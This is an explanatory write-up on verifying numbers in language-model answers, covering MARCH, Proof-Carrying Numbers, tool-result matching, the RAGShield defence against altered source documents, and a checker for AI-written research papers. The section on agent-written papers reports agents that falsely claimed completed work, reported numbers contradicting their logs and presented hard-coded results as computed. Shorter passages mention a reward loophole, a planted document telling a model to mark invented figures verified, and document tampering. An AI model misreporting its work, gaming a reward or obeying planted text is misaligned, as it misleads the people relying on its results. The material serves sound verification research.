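MARCH could catch the misattributed margin in the invented company answer. If the Proposer's question specified the operating margin in 2024, the Checker would find only the figure for 2025. If the question were just "What was the operating margin?", the Checker would find 18.1% and the error would be missed. The correct growth rate of 9.3% could cause a false alarm, because the instructions forbid the Checker to infer anything the documents don't state. "About 12,500" employees could also cause one, because the numbers have to match exactly.

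The questions can also reveal how the answer framed the facts, even when the answer itself is hidden from the Checker. In an example from the paper, the Solver wrote that 52–59% of patients with a form of parkinsonism had hallucinations. The Proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of the range, which assumed that the documents gave a single range. The documents instead reported 52% for one group of patients and 59% for another. The Checker found those two numbers, and both matched the answer.

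MARCH is mainly a training method. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either 4,721 biomedical questions or 9,000 general ones, with documents but no reference answers. The reward was 0 if every number matched and −1 otherwise, and it applied to both the Solver's answer and the Checker's. To reduce random errors, the Checker answered several times and the majority answer was used.

This reward has a loophole, because an answer with fewer questions has fewer chances to fail. The number of questions fell during training, but an instruction to write at least three largely stopped the decline.

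Training made the model's answers more faithful to the documents, raising its average score on two sets of faithfulness tests from 55% to 75%. On a third set, FACTS Grounding, its score rose from 57% to 85% with the biomedical training data and to 80% with the general data. Another language model judged the answers. The researchers reported results from the training checkpoint that did best on these same tests, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

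The scores show that the Solver improved, but they don't measure how many wrong numbers the Checker catches. Training both roles usually worked better than training the Solver alone, with average scores of 61% versus 59% on the general data and 59% versus 54% on the biomedical data. The experiments don't compare the Checker with one that can see the answer, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the answer.

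### The cost in model calls

The methods differ enormously in cost. The following counts are for checking an existing answer of eight sentences with one claim each:

| Check | Calls to a large model |
|---|---|
| Judge that reads the hedges | 1 |
| Second model that reads the answer | 1 |
| MARCH's Proposer and Checker, one run each | 2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier, 20 samples | 20, plus 160 runs of a small model |
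| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no question, 4 samples | 36 |
| Semantic entropy, claim by claim | 161, plus runs of a small model |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no question, 20 samples | 180 |

Of the 180 calls, 20 generate new passages and 160 answer a yes-or-no question about one sentence and one of those passages. Of the 161 calls, one splits the text, two per claim write the questions and 18 per claim answer them. For a single short question, semantic entropy needs only ten new answers. Grouping them takes 18 more calls if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ, unless a small model does the grouping.

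Calls also vary in size. Generating a new passage takes far more compute than answering yes or no, and the MARCH Checker has to read all the documents. Most of the calls can run at the same time, so 180 calls don't take 180 times as long as one. Developers can often use fewer calls, too. SelfCheckGPT's passage scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings when it used 4 samples and 0.78 when it used 20. A MARCH-trained model needs no extra calls if the developer relies on the training and leaves out the check.

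## Proof-Carrying Numbers and the matching of figures to tool results

When a model takes its figures from a tool, the right values are already in the tool log, but the model may still copy them wrongly. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from databases and cites the query behind each number. One author checked 50 of these numbers by hand and found that 86% matched the cited result, 10% didn't, and the rest were unclear. None of the queries was clearly wrong, so the errors probably arose when the model turned tables into sentences.

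### From a sentence to a verdict

A numerical grounding check has six steps:

1. Find the numbers in the answer.
2. Set aside numbers that aren't quantities, such as dates and list numbers.
3. Convert units, scales and percentages to a common form.
4. Collect the values in the tool results.
5. Look for a value that agrees with each number, within a tolerance.
6. Decide what to do with numbers that have no match.

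Programs usually find numbers with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. aifinhub's *How Hallucination Detector works* lists the patterns that a small tool for financial text uses to find currency amounts, percentages, dates and plain numbers of at least four digits. Such patterns miss numbers written as words, like "twelve thousand", and comparisons like "revenue doubled".

Many numbers in prose aren't quantities. A "3" may start a list item, and "10-K" is the name of a form. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of research papers written by AI, keeps only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, because whole numbers in such papers are mostly counts, indices and years. In the invented answer about a company's finances, this rule would drop 12,500 and also $640 million, the only figure without a source. A checker for business text needs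 narrower exclusions. It should also keep years as context. Looking up "2024" as a value is pointless, but the year determines which margin the sentence is about.

Matching "$4.81 billion" to a tool result is easy if the tool returns dollars, because the figure only has to be converted to 4,810,000,000. But many tools return 4,812.3 and give the unit, millions, only in a column header or not at all. The unit can even depend on the date. On the forms large US investors use to report their holdings, values are in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars afterwards, as Zhu, White and colleagues explain in *NumTrace* (2026), a test of models that read company filings. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands and reported $542 as "$0.54 million".

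Percentages cause similar trouble, since a tool may return a margin as 18.1 or as 0.181. If the format isn't specified, a checker can try both, but every extra reading gives a wrong number another chance to match. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Its program first pairs each quantity in a summary with the source quantity that has the same entity and property. It then checks that both have the same physical dimension before comparing their sizes, so a length can't match a mass with the same digits.

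The checker should take the tool values from the application's log and record where each one appeared, such as its field name or its row and column. It should leave out identifiers and timestamps, which only add chance matches. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), a system for financial research, also excludes every file that the model wrote or edited, even if its contents match a file from the calculation engine. The commercial checker described in TruthVouch's *Data-Grounded Verification* extracts the data from the messages sent to the model. It therefore needs no database connection, but it has to identify whether a tool, the user or the model wrote each part of those messages.

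### How close is close enough

A sensible tolerance follows from the precision of the statement. If *u* is the size of one unit in the last stated digit, a stated number *x* matches a tool value *v* when

|*x* − *v*| ≤ *u*/2.

The last digit in "$4.81 billion" stands for $10 million, so the tolerance is half that, $5 million. The tool returned $4,812.3 million, which is $2.3 million away, so the figure matches. "$4.8 billion" and "$5 billion" also match, because rounding to fewer digits widens the tolerance.

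The aifinhub tool instead accepts any value within 1%. That rule would accept a revenue of $4.86 billion, which is wrong, and reject $5 billion, which is a fair rounding. aifinhub warns that 1% is too loose for figures such as exact share counts.

A third option is to set the tolerance by the precision of the source. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a program that checks answers about US company filings, allows an error of half a unit in the last place that the filing reports. If a filing gives revenue as $4,812 million, the tolerance is $0.5 million. Taken literally, the rule rejects "$4.81 billion", so it works better for questions that ask for the full figure than for a chatbot's summary.

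A whole number that ends in zeros may be exact or rounded. If the tool's value is 12,460, "12,500 employees" fails as an exact figure but passes as one rounded to the nearest hundred. A strict checker treats the number as exact unless the text contains a word such as "about". In *FinGround*, another checker for answers about company filings, wording such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of false alarms (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

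### Numbers without a match

A number without a match is unsupported, but it may still be correct. Hall and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: verified, violated if the evidence contradicts the number, and abstain if the program can't establish the necessary facts or formula.

How a system handles a failed check depends partly on when the check runs. TruthVouch checks the answer after the user has received it, which adds no delay, but the user may already have acted on a wrong figure. The Vibe-Trading system checks each draft before release. If a number fails, the system tries to repair the reference, fetch the missing evidence or have the model revise the draft. If none of this works, it removes the unsupported figures and checks the rest again, or withholds the answer.

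A strict check that blocks unsupported figures can also keep correct results from reaching the user. Wu and colleagues ran four trials with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the model calculated and saved the right results in all four. Only one answer reached the user in full. Two lost figures that the check couldn't support, and in the fourth trial the system withheld confirmation of results that it had saved correctly. Four trials are too few to establish how often this happens.

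### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

This kind of check involves guessing which tool value a number came from. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) removes the guesswork by having the model attach an identifier to each number. Solatorio works at the World Bank, whose official statistics people increasingly reach through chatbots.

Under PCN, the data source sends each value as a claim record with seven parts: an identifier, the indicator, the entity, the time, the value, the unit and metadata such as the dataset version. In a demonstration, a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The tool returns a record with the identifier 0328, the indicator "GDP growth (annual %)" and the value 5.69201612823412. The prompt requires the model to put every number it takes from a tool inside a tag containing the record's identifier. The program that displays the answer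 looks up the record for each tag and compares the record's value with the tagged number.

A policy determines which kinds of match count. Let *x* be the displayed number, converted to the record's unit, and *v* the value in the record. PCN has four modes:

- **Exact:** *x* = *v*.
- **Rounded:** round(*x*, *d*) = round(*v*, *d*), where *d* is a number of decimals.
- **Alias:** *x* · *s* = *v* for some scale *s* on a permitted list, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
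- **Tolerance:** |*x* − *v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v*|), and the text contains a permitted qualifier such as "about". Here δ is an absolute margin and ρ a relative one.

A figure passes if it matches under any one of the modes the policy allows. In the demonstration, the policy allowed only exact matches, so the program displayed a warning next to the model's figure of 5.69%, even though it was correctly rounded.

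Each number gets one of three labels. It is *verified* if it has a tag and passes, *flagged* if it has a tag and fails, and *bare* if it has no tag. A bare number appears without any mark.

Solatorio proves several properties of this scheme. It is sound, meaning that every verified number matches some claim record under the policy. It is also fail-closed, meaning that a number with no tag, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison never counts as verified. A stricter policy can remove verified labels but never add them. The proofs are short because these properties follow almost directly from the definitions. The properties are still useful to developers because they hold even if the model or the prompt changes.

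The guarantees of Proof-Carrying Numbers hold only because the display program awards the "verified" mark. If the model awarded it, the model could write "verified" next to an invented number, and a malicious document could instruct it to do so. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a prompt is guidance and can't enforce anything.

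The prototype in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) instead uses a second model to compare each claim with the results of a data analysis. The model tags the claim as correct or wrong and points to any value that conflicts with it. It can assess relationships between values, which PCN does not check, but its tags are also model output and can be wrong.

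Even under PCN, a model can type a tick after a bare number, and a reader might think the number is verified although the program won't count it as such. The interface should remove such symbols or draw its own marks in a form that ordinary text can't imitate.

### What the guarantee leaves out

PCN can only verify numbers that the model tags. Solatorio writes that early experiments suggest models do this "with reasonable recall" but gives no figure, so the share of numbers that get tagged is unknown. That share affects how likely a number without a verified mark is to be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, that the check catches every tagged number that is wrong, and that the model tags right and wrong numbers equally often. If it tags 70% of them, 335 numbers lack a verified mark and 15% of those are wrong. If it tags 95%, only about 98 lack the mark and 51% of those are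 wrong. At the lower rate, readers would soon ignore missing marks. A developer could reduce the problem by running an ordinary grounding check on the untagged numbers.

Loose policies create a second gap by letting wrong figures pass. In Solatorio's example, a policy that rounds to whole numbers allows growth of 5.7% to appear as 6%. But the rounded mode rounds both the stored and displayed values, so a displayed 6.4% also passes, because both round to 6. A better rule would round only the stored value, to as many decimals as the answer displays. Then 6 would pass, while 6.4 and 6.0 would fail. The program would have to keep the displayed number as text, because converting it to a number removes the difference between 6 and 6.0. Solatorio suggests one decimal for growth rates, which would reject even the 6%.

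The alias mode has a similar flaw, because its formula doesn't require the scale word to appear in the answer. If a record contains $5,000 and the policy permits thousands, a displayed "$5" passes, since 5 × 1,000 = 5,000.

In PCN, a tag can also specify which mode to apply. If the application used the mode specified in the tag, the model could select a loose one for a doubtful number. The World Bank describes a safer arrangement in which the policy is supplied with the data.

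The largest gap is that PCN compares the number with the record but doesn't check the sentence around it. "Growth fell to 5.7%" gets a verified mark even if growth rose to that figure. So does "5.7% in 2023" if the tag points to the record for 2024. The program doesn't compare the years, though a reader could notice the conflict by opening the record's details, which include the correct year. *Data analysis (Data360)*, the World Bank's guide to the chatbot in which it offers PCN, warns users that the marks are "not legal or audit sign-off".

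A program can check more of the sentence if it checks a number's value and its meaning separately. Zhu and colleagues compare the entity, concept, period, unit and scope of each number with those of its source. In one case from their test, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in the game publisher Take-Two. The filing does contain 256, but that was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A check of the value alone accepts the answer. Comparing meanings requires tagged sources and rules that take much more work to prepare than a list of values, but it addresses the most common kind of failure in that test.

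Wu and colleagues tested a narrower version, which checks only that a value comes from the simulation run the claim names. They wrote 24 claims about two simulated investment strategies, and the check was correct on all 24. When they pooled the values of both runs, it accepted all eight claims that assigned one run's value to the other.

### The company answer, checked

The invented company answer contains five figures to check. The last column assumes that the model tags every number it took from the tool and that PCN's policy allows suitable rounding.

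| Figure in the answer | Evidence in the tool results | Value check | PCN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.81 billion revenue in 2025 | 4,812,300,000 | Match after scaling | Verified |
| 9.3% growth | No such value, but the two revenues give 9.32% | Match after recalculation | Bare |
| 18.1% margin in 2024 | 0.181, for 2025 | Match, although the year is wrong | Verified |
| "About 12,500" employees | 12,460 | Match because of "about" | Verified |
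| $640 million on research | Nothing | No match | Bare |

The revenue figure fails in PCN's alias mode, which requires exact equality after scaling, because 4.81 × 10⁹ does not equal 4,812,300,000. The figure passes only if the program converts it to dollars and then rounds both numbers to the nearest ten million, or stores the record in billions.

The growth rate is (4,812.3 − 4,402.1) / 4,402.1 = 9.32%, which rounds to the stated 9.3%. The stated headcount differs from the tool's value by 0.3%, which is within any reasonable margin for "about". Without that word, the headcount would fail under the strict reading.

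The research budget is unsupported. No sum, difference, product or ratio of two returned values comes to $640 million either.

The margin is the worst case because the value check accepts a wrong answer. To catch the error, the program has to compare "2024" in the sentence with the field name, "Operating margin, 2025". This is harder when the year appears two sentences earlier in the answer.

Under its published rules, the aifinhub tool would do badly on this answer. It also counts the two years as claims, and both pass because they occur somewhere in the source. Revenue and headcount pass too. The tool looks up percentages only as written, so 9.3% and 18.1% both fail, the first wrongly and the second only because the source has 0.181. The score is four out of seven, or 57%, which the tool displays in red as "probable fabrication". The warning is justified, but two of the three failures behind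 it are unrelated to the answer's actual errors.

### Numbers the model calculated

PCN leaves derived numbers, such as growth rates, to future work. A checker can either recalculate such a number from a declared formula or try every combination of tool values to see whether one produces it.

In Vibe-Trading, the model adds hidden notes to each draft that link its numbers to particular tool calls or runs. For a derived number, the notes also give the formula. The program confirms the inputs, repeats the calculation and removes the notes before the user sees the answer.

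A calculation can use real figures and correct arithmetic but the wrong formula. If a model divides the increase in revenue by the later year's revenue, it gets 8.5%, which isn't the growth rate because growth is measured against the earlier year. Hall and colleagues' VeriFin avoids this error by never taking the formula from the answer. It looks for the formula in the question, in the calculation rules that companies file with their accounts, in a registry of standard definitions or in the text of the filing. If none of these settles the formula, VeriFin abstains. It takes the inputs from XBRL, a system of machine-readable tags that give the concept, period and unit of each figure in a filing.

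The researchers tested VeriFin on answers to 600 questions about company accounts. Of the answers by the model Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 correct ones and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong. This is an impressive result, but the test favoured VeriFin because the researchers built the questions from the same filed calculation rules that it uses. VeriFin also accepted no answer known to be wrong on selected questions from two older test sets.

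FinGround uses a library of 47 formula templates and allows a difference of 0.5%. In a four-week trial with 24 financial analysts, users found 27 errors it had missed. Of these, 56% were in calculations whose inputs were outside the text the system had retrieved. Recalculation needs every input, so gaps in the log affect it more than they affect a simple lookup.

Rounding causes false alarms too. If the model rounds the two revenues to 4.8 and 4.4 billion before it calculates the growth rate, it gets 9.1% instead of the exact 9.3%. The difference is small but larger than the stated precision allows. The checker can report such near misses separately, with both figures.

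Searching all combinations needs no formula, but its matches mean much less. With *n* tool values there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and each gives a percentage change. Thirty values give 870. If these changes were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the number that fell by chance in a window of width *w* points would average

*n*(*n* − 1) · *w* / 100.

A percentage given to one decimal place matches any value within a 0.1-point window. If the 870 changes were evenly spread, an invented figure would match about 0.9 of them on average by chance. If they were also independent, at least one would match 58% of the time. Real changes often cluster at low values, where invented growth rates also tend to be, so chance matches are more likely. Including sums, differences and ratios in the search produces even more chance matches.

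Restricting the search restores most of its value. If the 30 values are ten quantities over three years, a growth rate should compare an earlier and a later value of the same quantity. That leaves 30 pairs and, on the same assumptions, an average of 0.03 chance matches.

Plain lookups have the same problem when the tool returns a lot of data. Suppose a log contains 200 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. An invented score of 0.83 will match two scores on average, while an invented 0.8314 will match 0.02 scores on average. *Beyond fabrication* therefore marks values from bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because a summary statistic rarely comes from raw data.

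### When someone alters the source

All of these checks trust the source, but someone may have altered it. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) considers an employee who changes a tax allowance from $15,000 to $15,500 in the documents behind a government chatbot. Solatorio proposes extending PCN with digital signatures, which would expose tampering by outsiders, but an insider with a valid signing key could sign the altered document.

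Other defences compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find passages that stand out. They mostly miss altered figures because the topic stays the same. Changing $15,000 to $65,000 left the embeddings of the two passages with a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1.

RAGShield compares the values themselves. It extracts each amount or percentage along with what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for single filers, and stores both in a registry. Patil built the registry from the documents, so in practice a value is "official" when several passages agree on it. When a new document gives a different value, the program flags it as disputed or suspicious. It also checks changes against a calendar of official updates, since US tax amounts normally change once a year and a change in June would be odd.

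Linking amounts to their subjects was the hardest part. Many sentences in tax guidance read like "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly" and don't name the allowance. With 45 patterns applied to each sentence separately, the program found a subject for 40.5% of the amounts. Adding more patterns, and a rule that assigns a sentence the subject of a nearby one, raised this to 99.8%. But this figure counts an amount even if its subject is wrong.

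For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax authority. The registry contained 199 kinds of value, of which 86 appeared in at least two passages. Patil altered each of those 86 in five ways, adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or lowering the amount by about 3% to imitate the previous year's figure. RAGShield caught all 430 attacks, while a defence based on embeddings missed 81.6% of them.

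All 430 attacks targeted values with a second copy in the registry, so the result does not cover the 113 of 199 kinds of value that had none. The test for false alarms used 100 general passages from Wikipedia, in which the program found no government amounts to check. Its zero false alarms are therefore little evidence of how it would perform on ordinary tax documents. Those contain worked examples whose amounts differ from the official ones for good reason, and a consistency check could easily flag them.

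Patil also tried seven ways of disguising an altered number. Four never worked, but three always did: writing the amount in words, abbreviating it as "$15.5K", and giving it as "103.3%" of the previous year's amount. In every successful case, the program failed to extract the number. Patil argues that such formats also make it harder for the model to repeat the false value. That may hold for TinyLlama, the model in the experiments, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, but current models read "$15.5K" without difficulty.

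When TinyLlama answered eight questions from altered documents, it got all eight wrong without RAGShield and one wrong with it. The remaining error occurred because the program's conversion step, which any numerical check depends on, failed to treat $185.00 and $185 as the same amount.

The registry also works only if most of its sources are correct. In a smaller test with three simulated sources, detection was 83% when all three were correct and 88% when two were corrupt. The increase is misleading because, with a corrupt majority, the program may flag the correct value. For important figures, an operator should therefore fill the registry from the agency's published tables and keep it where the people who edit the chatbot's documents can't change it.

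## Real numbers attached to the wrong result in AI-written papers

The wrong margin in the company answer was made up for illustration, but papers written by AI agents contain many real errors. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, often for hours, running code and using other tools. *Beyond fabrication* traced numbers in such papers back to the agents' files to measure how often an unsupported number is missing from the files and how often it is there but belongs to something else. Better record-keeping could prevent many errors of the second kind, but it wouldn't stop an agent from making numbers up.

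### The papers and their files

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents on the same 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The problems were follow-ups that ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, had proposed to their own papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up must meet. For each problem, the agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a new paper with their own code and logs. The instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to a log entry.

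GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times. To pass the integrity gate, a submission had to meet every criterion for honest reporting. Only 21 passed: 11 by GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. No submission met all the scientists' conditions. Of the 114 that failed the gate, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed completed work. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

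The figure of 21 depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions and passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few submissions that could be chance. The researchers didn't determine which judge was right where the two disagreed.

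A failed gate also doesn't show what kind of error the agent made. In typical cases, the judge noted that a paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. These agents did most of the work they described, but not all of it.

### Labelling the numbers by hand

Lee and colleagues released the agents' complete working folders, so anyone can look for the source of a number. *Beyond fabrication* sampled 18 submissions, one of which had no numbers to label, and labelled 256 numbers from the other 17. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files. The annotator didn't see the verdict of the automatic checker that the study was testing.

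| Label | Development sample | Confirmation sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for this quantity | 112 | 46 | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value appears only for something else | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Not found | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a chosen setting | 33 | 12 | 45 |

The researchers drew the confirmation sample from new submissions after they had fixed the checker's rules. In both samples, they deliberately included many numbers that the checker had certified, to have enough to measure its precision. The raw shares in the table therefore don't describe a typical paper. For estimates about whole papers, they weighted each label by how many numbers it stood for.

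Two members of the team labelled the same 48 numbers in the confirmation sample and agreed on 45. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the first annotator had changed four labels after a review with an AI assistant found that they broke the written rules. Before those changes, the two had agreed on 41. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers from the development sample without seeing the earlier labels, only 15 matched. Every change was towards "wrong source", so some of the numbers labelled traceable in that sample are probably misattributed.

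### The split between misattributed and absent numbers

After excluding the 45 settings and extraction errors, 53 of the remaining 211 numbers were unsupported. The agent's files contained 47 of these, but as the value of something else. Those 47 make up 81% of unsupported numbers when weighted to represent the papers. The other six don't prove fabrication either, since some came from earlier literature and others may be calculations that the agent never saved.

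The misattributed numbers follow a few patterns:

| Error | Number in the paper | Where the files have that number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | Relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The final fidelity of the baseline, the method it should beat |
| Wrong averaging | Mean error over three repetitions | The error of one repetition, or the absolute error instead of the relative one |
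| Wrong condition | Error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | An error of 0.1437 for a version that used learned inputs |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

The second error is especially serious because it credits the new method with the baseline's performance. A reader who searched the files for 0.9992 would find it and might think the claim was correct.

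### Why searching for the number isn't enough

A program that searches the files makes the same mistake. The value match in *Beyond fabrication* accepts a number if any entry in the result files rounds to it. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in the confirmation sample and 95% in the half of the development sample set aside for testing. Over all 211 numbers, 76% of those it accepted were traceable, compared with 75% if it had accepted every number.

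The files contain so many numbers that even a wrong number will usually match one of them. To measure this, the researchers added 7 to the last digit of 1,351 numbers from the development papers, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590. 87% of these deliberately wrong values still matched something in the files.

That result also weakens the study's main finding. If an agent made up a number, the files would probably contain it by coincidence. The 47 misattributed numbers are 89% of the unsupported ones, about the share one would expect if the agents had invented all 53. For example, the agent is unlikely to have copied the 1.57 from a timer reading into a sentence about quantum operations, and more likely calculated the multiplier or made it up.

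Coincidence probably doesn't explain most of the cases, though. With bulk data such as long lists excluded, 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers (91%) still had a match, compared with 72% of the altered values. The paper describes only "a few cases" as matches with unrelated lines. A standard deviation in place of a mean, or a baseline's score in place of the new method's, looks much more like a real mix-up. Still, the files can't prove where an agent got a number, so the 81% shows only that the value exists elsewhere.

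Earlier statistical checks, such as statcheck and the GRIM test, compare a paper only with itself. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used statcheck to recalculate over 250,000 p-values from the test statistics printed beside them, and found an inconsistency in half of the papers that used significance tests. The GRIM test flags averages that are impossible for the stated sample size, such as a mean of 3.48 from ten whole-number answers.

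### How the checker works

The checker in *Beyond fabrication* uses fixed rules and no language model. It skips plain whole numbers and numbers with only one significant digit. It looks for each remaining number in the agent's result files, but not in the paper, code or notes, because a number the agent wrote there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

The checker first looks in the files for the number given in the paper. An entry matches if it rounds to that number. For a percentage, the checker also tries 100 times the entry, so 0.0804 can match 8.04%. It ignores matches in bulk data.

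**2. Compare the words.** Each number in the paper has a context. In a sentence, this is the surrounding 160 characters. In a table, it is the row label, the column header and the caption. Each entry in a file also has a label, made up of words from its field name or line and from the file's name. The checker scores each matching entry by

score = *shared* / √(*all* · *context*),

where *shared* is the number of different words that appear in both the context and the label, *all* is the number that appear in either, and *context* is the number in the context. Common words such as "the" don't count. The number's score is the highest that any matching entry reaches.

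If the context has eight words, the label has four and they share three, the score is 3 / √(9 · 8) = 0.35. If they share only one, the score is 1 / √(11 · 8) = 0.11, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12.

**3. Try ten decoys.** Files often contain many similar results with similar labels, so a wrong number could get a good score by luck. The checker therefore moves the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last digit and scores each of these decoys in the same way. It then computes

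*p* = (1 + decoys that score at least as high) / 11.

With ten decoys, *p* is 0.09 if none scores as high as the real number and 0.18 if one does. The checker requires *p* to be at most 0.1, so the real number must score higher than every decoy.

A number that passes both tests is *certified*. A number that fails either test is *untraced* if it has no match outside bulk data, and *unattributed* if it has one. The researchers fixed both limits before anyone labelled a number, so they couldn't tune the limits to the labels.

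The checker skips whole numbers, so it can't catch either of the judge's examples above (the 400 passes through the data and the ten repetitions).

### Three numbers put through the checker

One agent wrote that an entropy rises "to 0.8749 bits". Two entries in its files match this value. The better match is labelled half_chain_entropy_bits and has the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. The sentence also contains the words "half-chain entropy" and "bits", and the match scores 0.38. None of the decoys, which run from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. The annotator labelled it traceable.

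Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, the part of a model that turns raw data into a more useful form. This value matches 24 entries, and the best-scoring one is a training setting. Its score of 0.11 is below the limit, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotator labelled the number as having the wrong source. The checker was right not to attribute it, but one more shared word would probably have lifted the score over the limit.

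In the invented company answer, the only figure the checker certifies is wrong. The checker skips 12,500 and $640 million because they are whole numbers. It can't match "$4.81 billion" to 4,812,300,000 because it converts only percentages. The growth rate of 9.3% isn't in the tool results at all. The remaining figure, a margin of "18.1% in 2024", matches 0.181, which is the value for 2025. If the context has ten words and shares "operating" and "margin" with the three-word label "Operating margin, 2025", the score is 2 / √(11 · 10) = 0.19. No decoy matches anything in such a small table, so the checker certifies the margin.

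This isn't a fair test of its accuracy, since it was built for research papers with large result files. But the test does show a weakness of word overlap, which can score two labels as a close match even when the one word that differs changes the meaning. Two long labels may also differ only in "mean" and "standard deviation", or "baseline" and "proposed".

### How often the checker is right

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotator had labelled 78 of those as traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the confirmation sample alone, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. When the results are weighted to represent whole papers, the checker certified about a third of the traceable numbers and 23% of all numbers in the confirmation sample.

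The researchers also measured what each part of the checker contributes. The last column gives the share of altered values, those with 7 added to the last digit, that each rule would certify:

| Rule | Numbers certified | Precision | Recall (weighted) | Altered values certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 76% | 100% | 87% |
| The same, without bulk data | 206 | 77% | 100% | 72% |
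| With the word score, but no decoys | 103 | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| With the decoys, but no minimum word score | 120 | 87% | 51% | 4% |
| Both tests | 85 | 92% | 35% | 1.3% |

Nearly all the protection against misattribution comes from the word score. The decoy test rejects numbers that match a plausible entry by coincidence. Such numbers were rare in the labelled sample but would be common in a paper with many invented figures. On the labelled numbers, adding the decoy test cuts recall from 54% to 35% without improving precision, so someone who trusts an agent not to invent results could leave it out and certify more numbers.

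The checker's precision also depends on what share of a paper's numbers are unsupported. The weighted results imply that it certifies around 4% of unsupported numbers. In the labelled papers, roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers were unsupported. If half of a paper's numbers were unsupported, about 90% of the certified ones would still be traceable, but if 80% were unsupported, only about 70% of the certified ones would be.

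One variant replaced the word count with embeddings, which compare meaning instead of exact words. At about the same precision on the numbers used for tuning, it certified 21 numbers in the test, while the original certified 57. Labels in result files are often abbreviations such as "rel_l2_std", where the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean, and a general measure of meaning can easily miss that distinction.

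### Claude Opus 5.5 as the verifier

A language model can read such labels and also understand the sentence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same guide, context and three candidate entries that the annotators had seen, and asked it for one of the four labels. The fairest comparison uses the 129 numbers that had played no part in tuning any method:

| Method | Numbers certified | Traceable among them | Precision | Recall |
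|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The recall figures here are unweighted, so they overstate the checker's recall. Even so, Opus 5.5 found nearly twice as many traceable numbers at the same precision.

Opus 5.5 had trouble with misattributed numbers, which are real but attached to the wrong result. Of the 211 numbers, 53 were unsupported, including 47 that were misattributed and six that the annotator couldn't find. Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 47 and none of the six, while the checker accepted 7 of the 53. Opus 5.5 probably had trouble because it was given an entry with the right value and a plausible label next to the sentence, which looks like confirmation. It also had no access to the other files, so it couldn't look for the correct entry.

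Combining the checker with Opus 5.5 works best. Numbers that both accepted were traceable in 51 of 52 cases, compared with 40 of 50 for those that only Opus 5.5 accepted. A reviewer could therefore skip the numbers both accepted and check those only Opus 5.5 accepted, starting with the ones behind the paper's main conclusions. The two methods aren't fully independent, though, because the checker's search picks the entries that Opus 5.5 sees.

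### What an uncertified number means

Most of the numbers the checker doesn't certify are still traceable. In the confirmation sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable, or 57% after weighting. In the development sample, the weighted share was 72%. In a paper with 100 numbers, the checker would certify about 23, and 44 or more of the remaining 77 would be traceable, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be a mistake.

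For 13 of the 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed, it found the right entry and the real number outscored every decoy, but the word score was just too low. This tends to happen in sentences that report several results at once. If two words match a four-word label, the score is 0.22 with eight words of context but only 0.10 with twenty. For another 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a generic label. For the last six, the decoys scored as well as the real number because the files contained dense tables of similar results.

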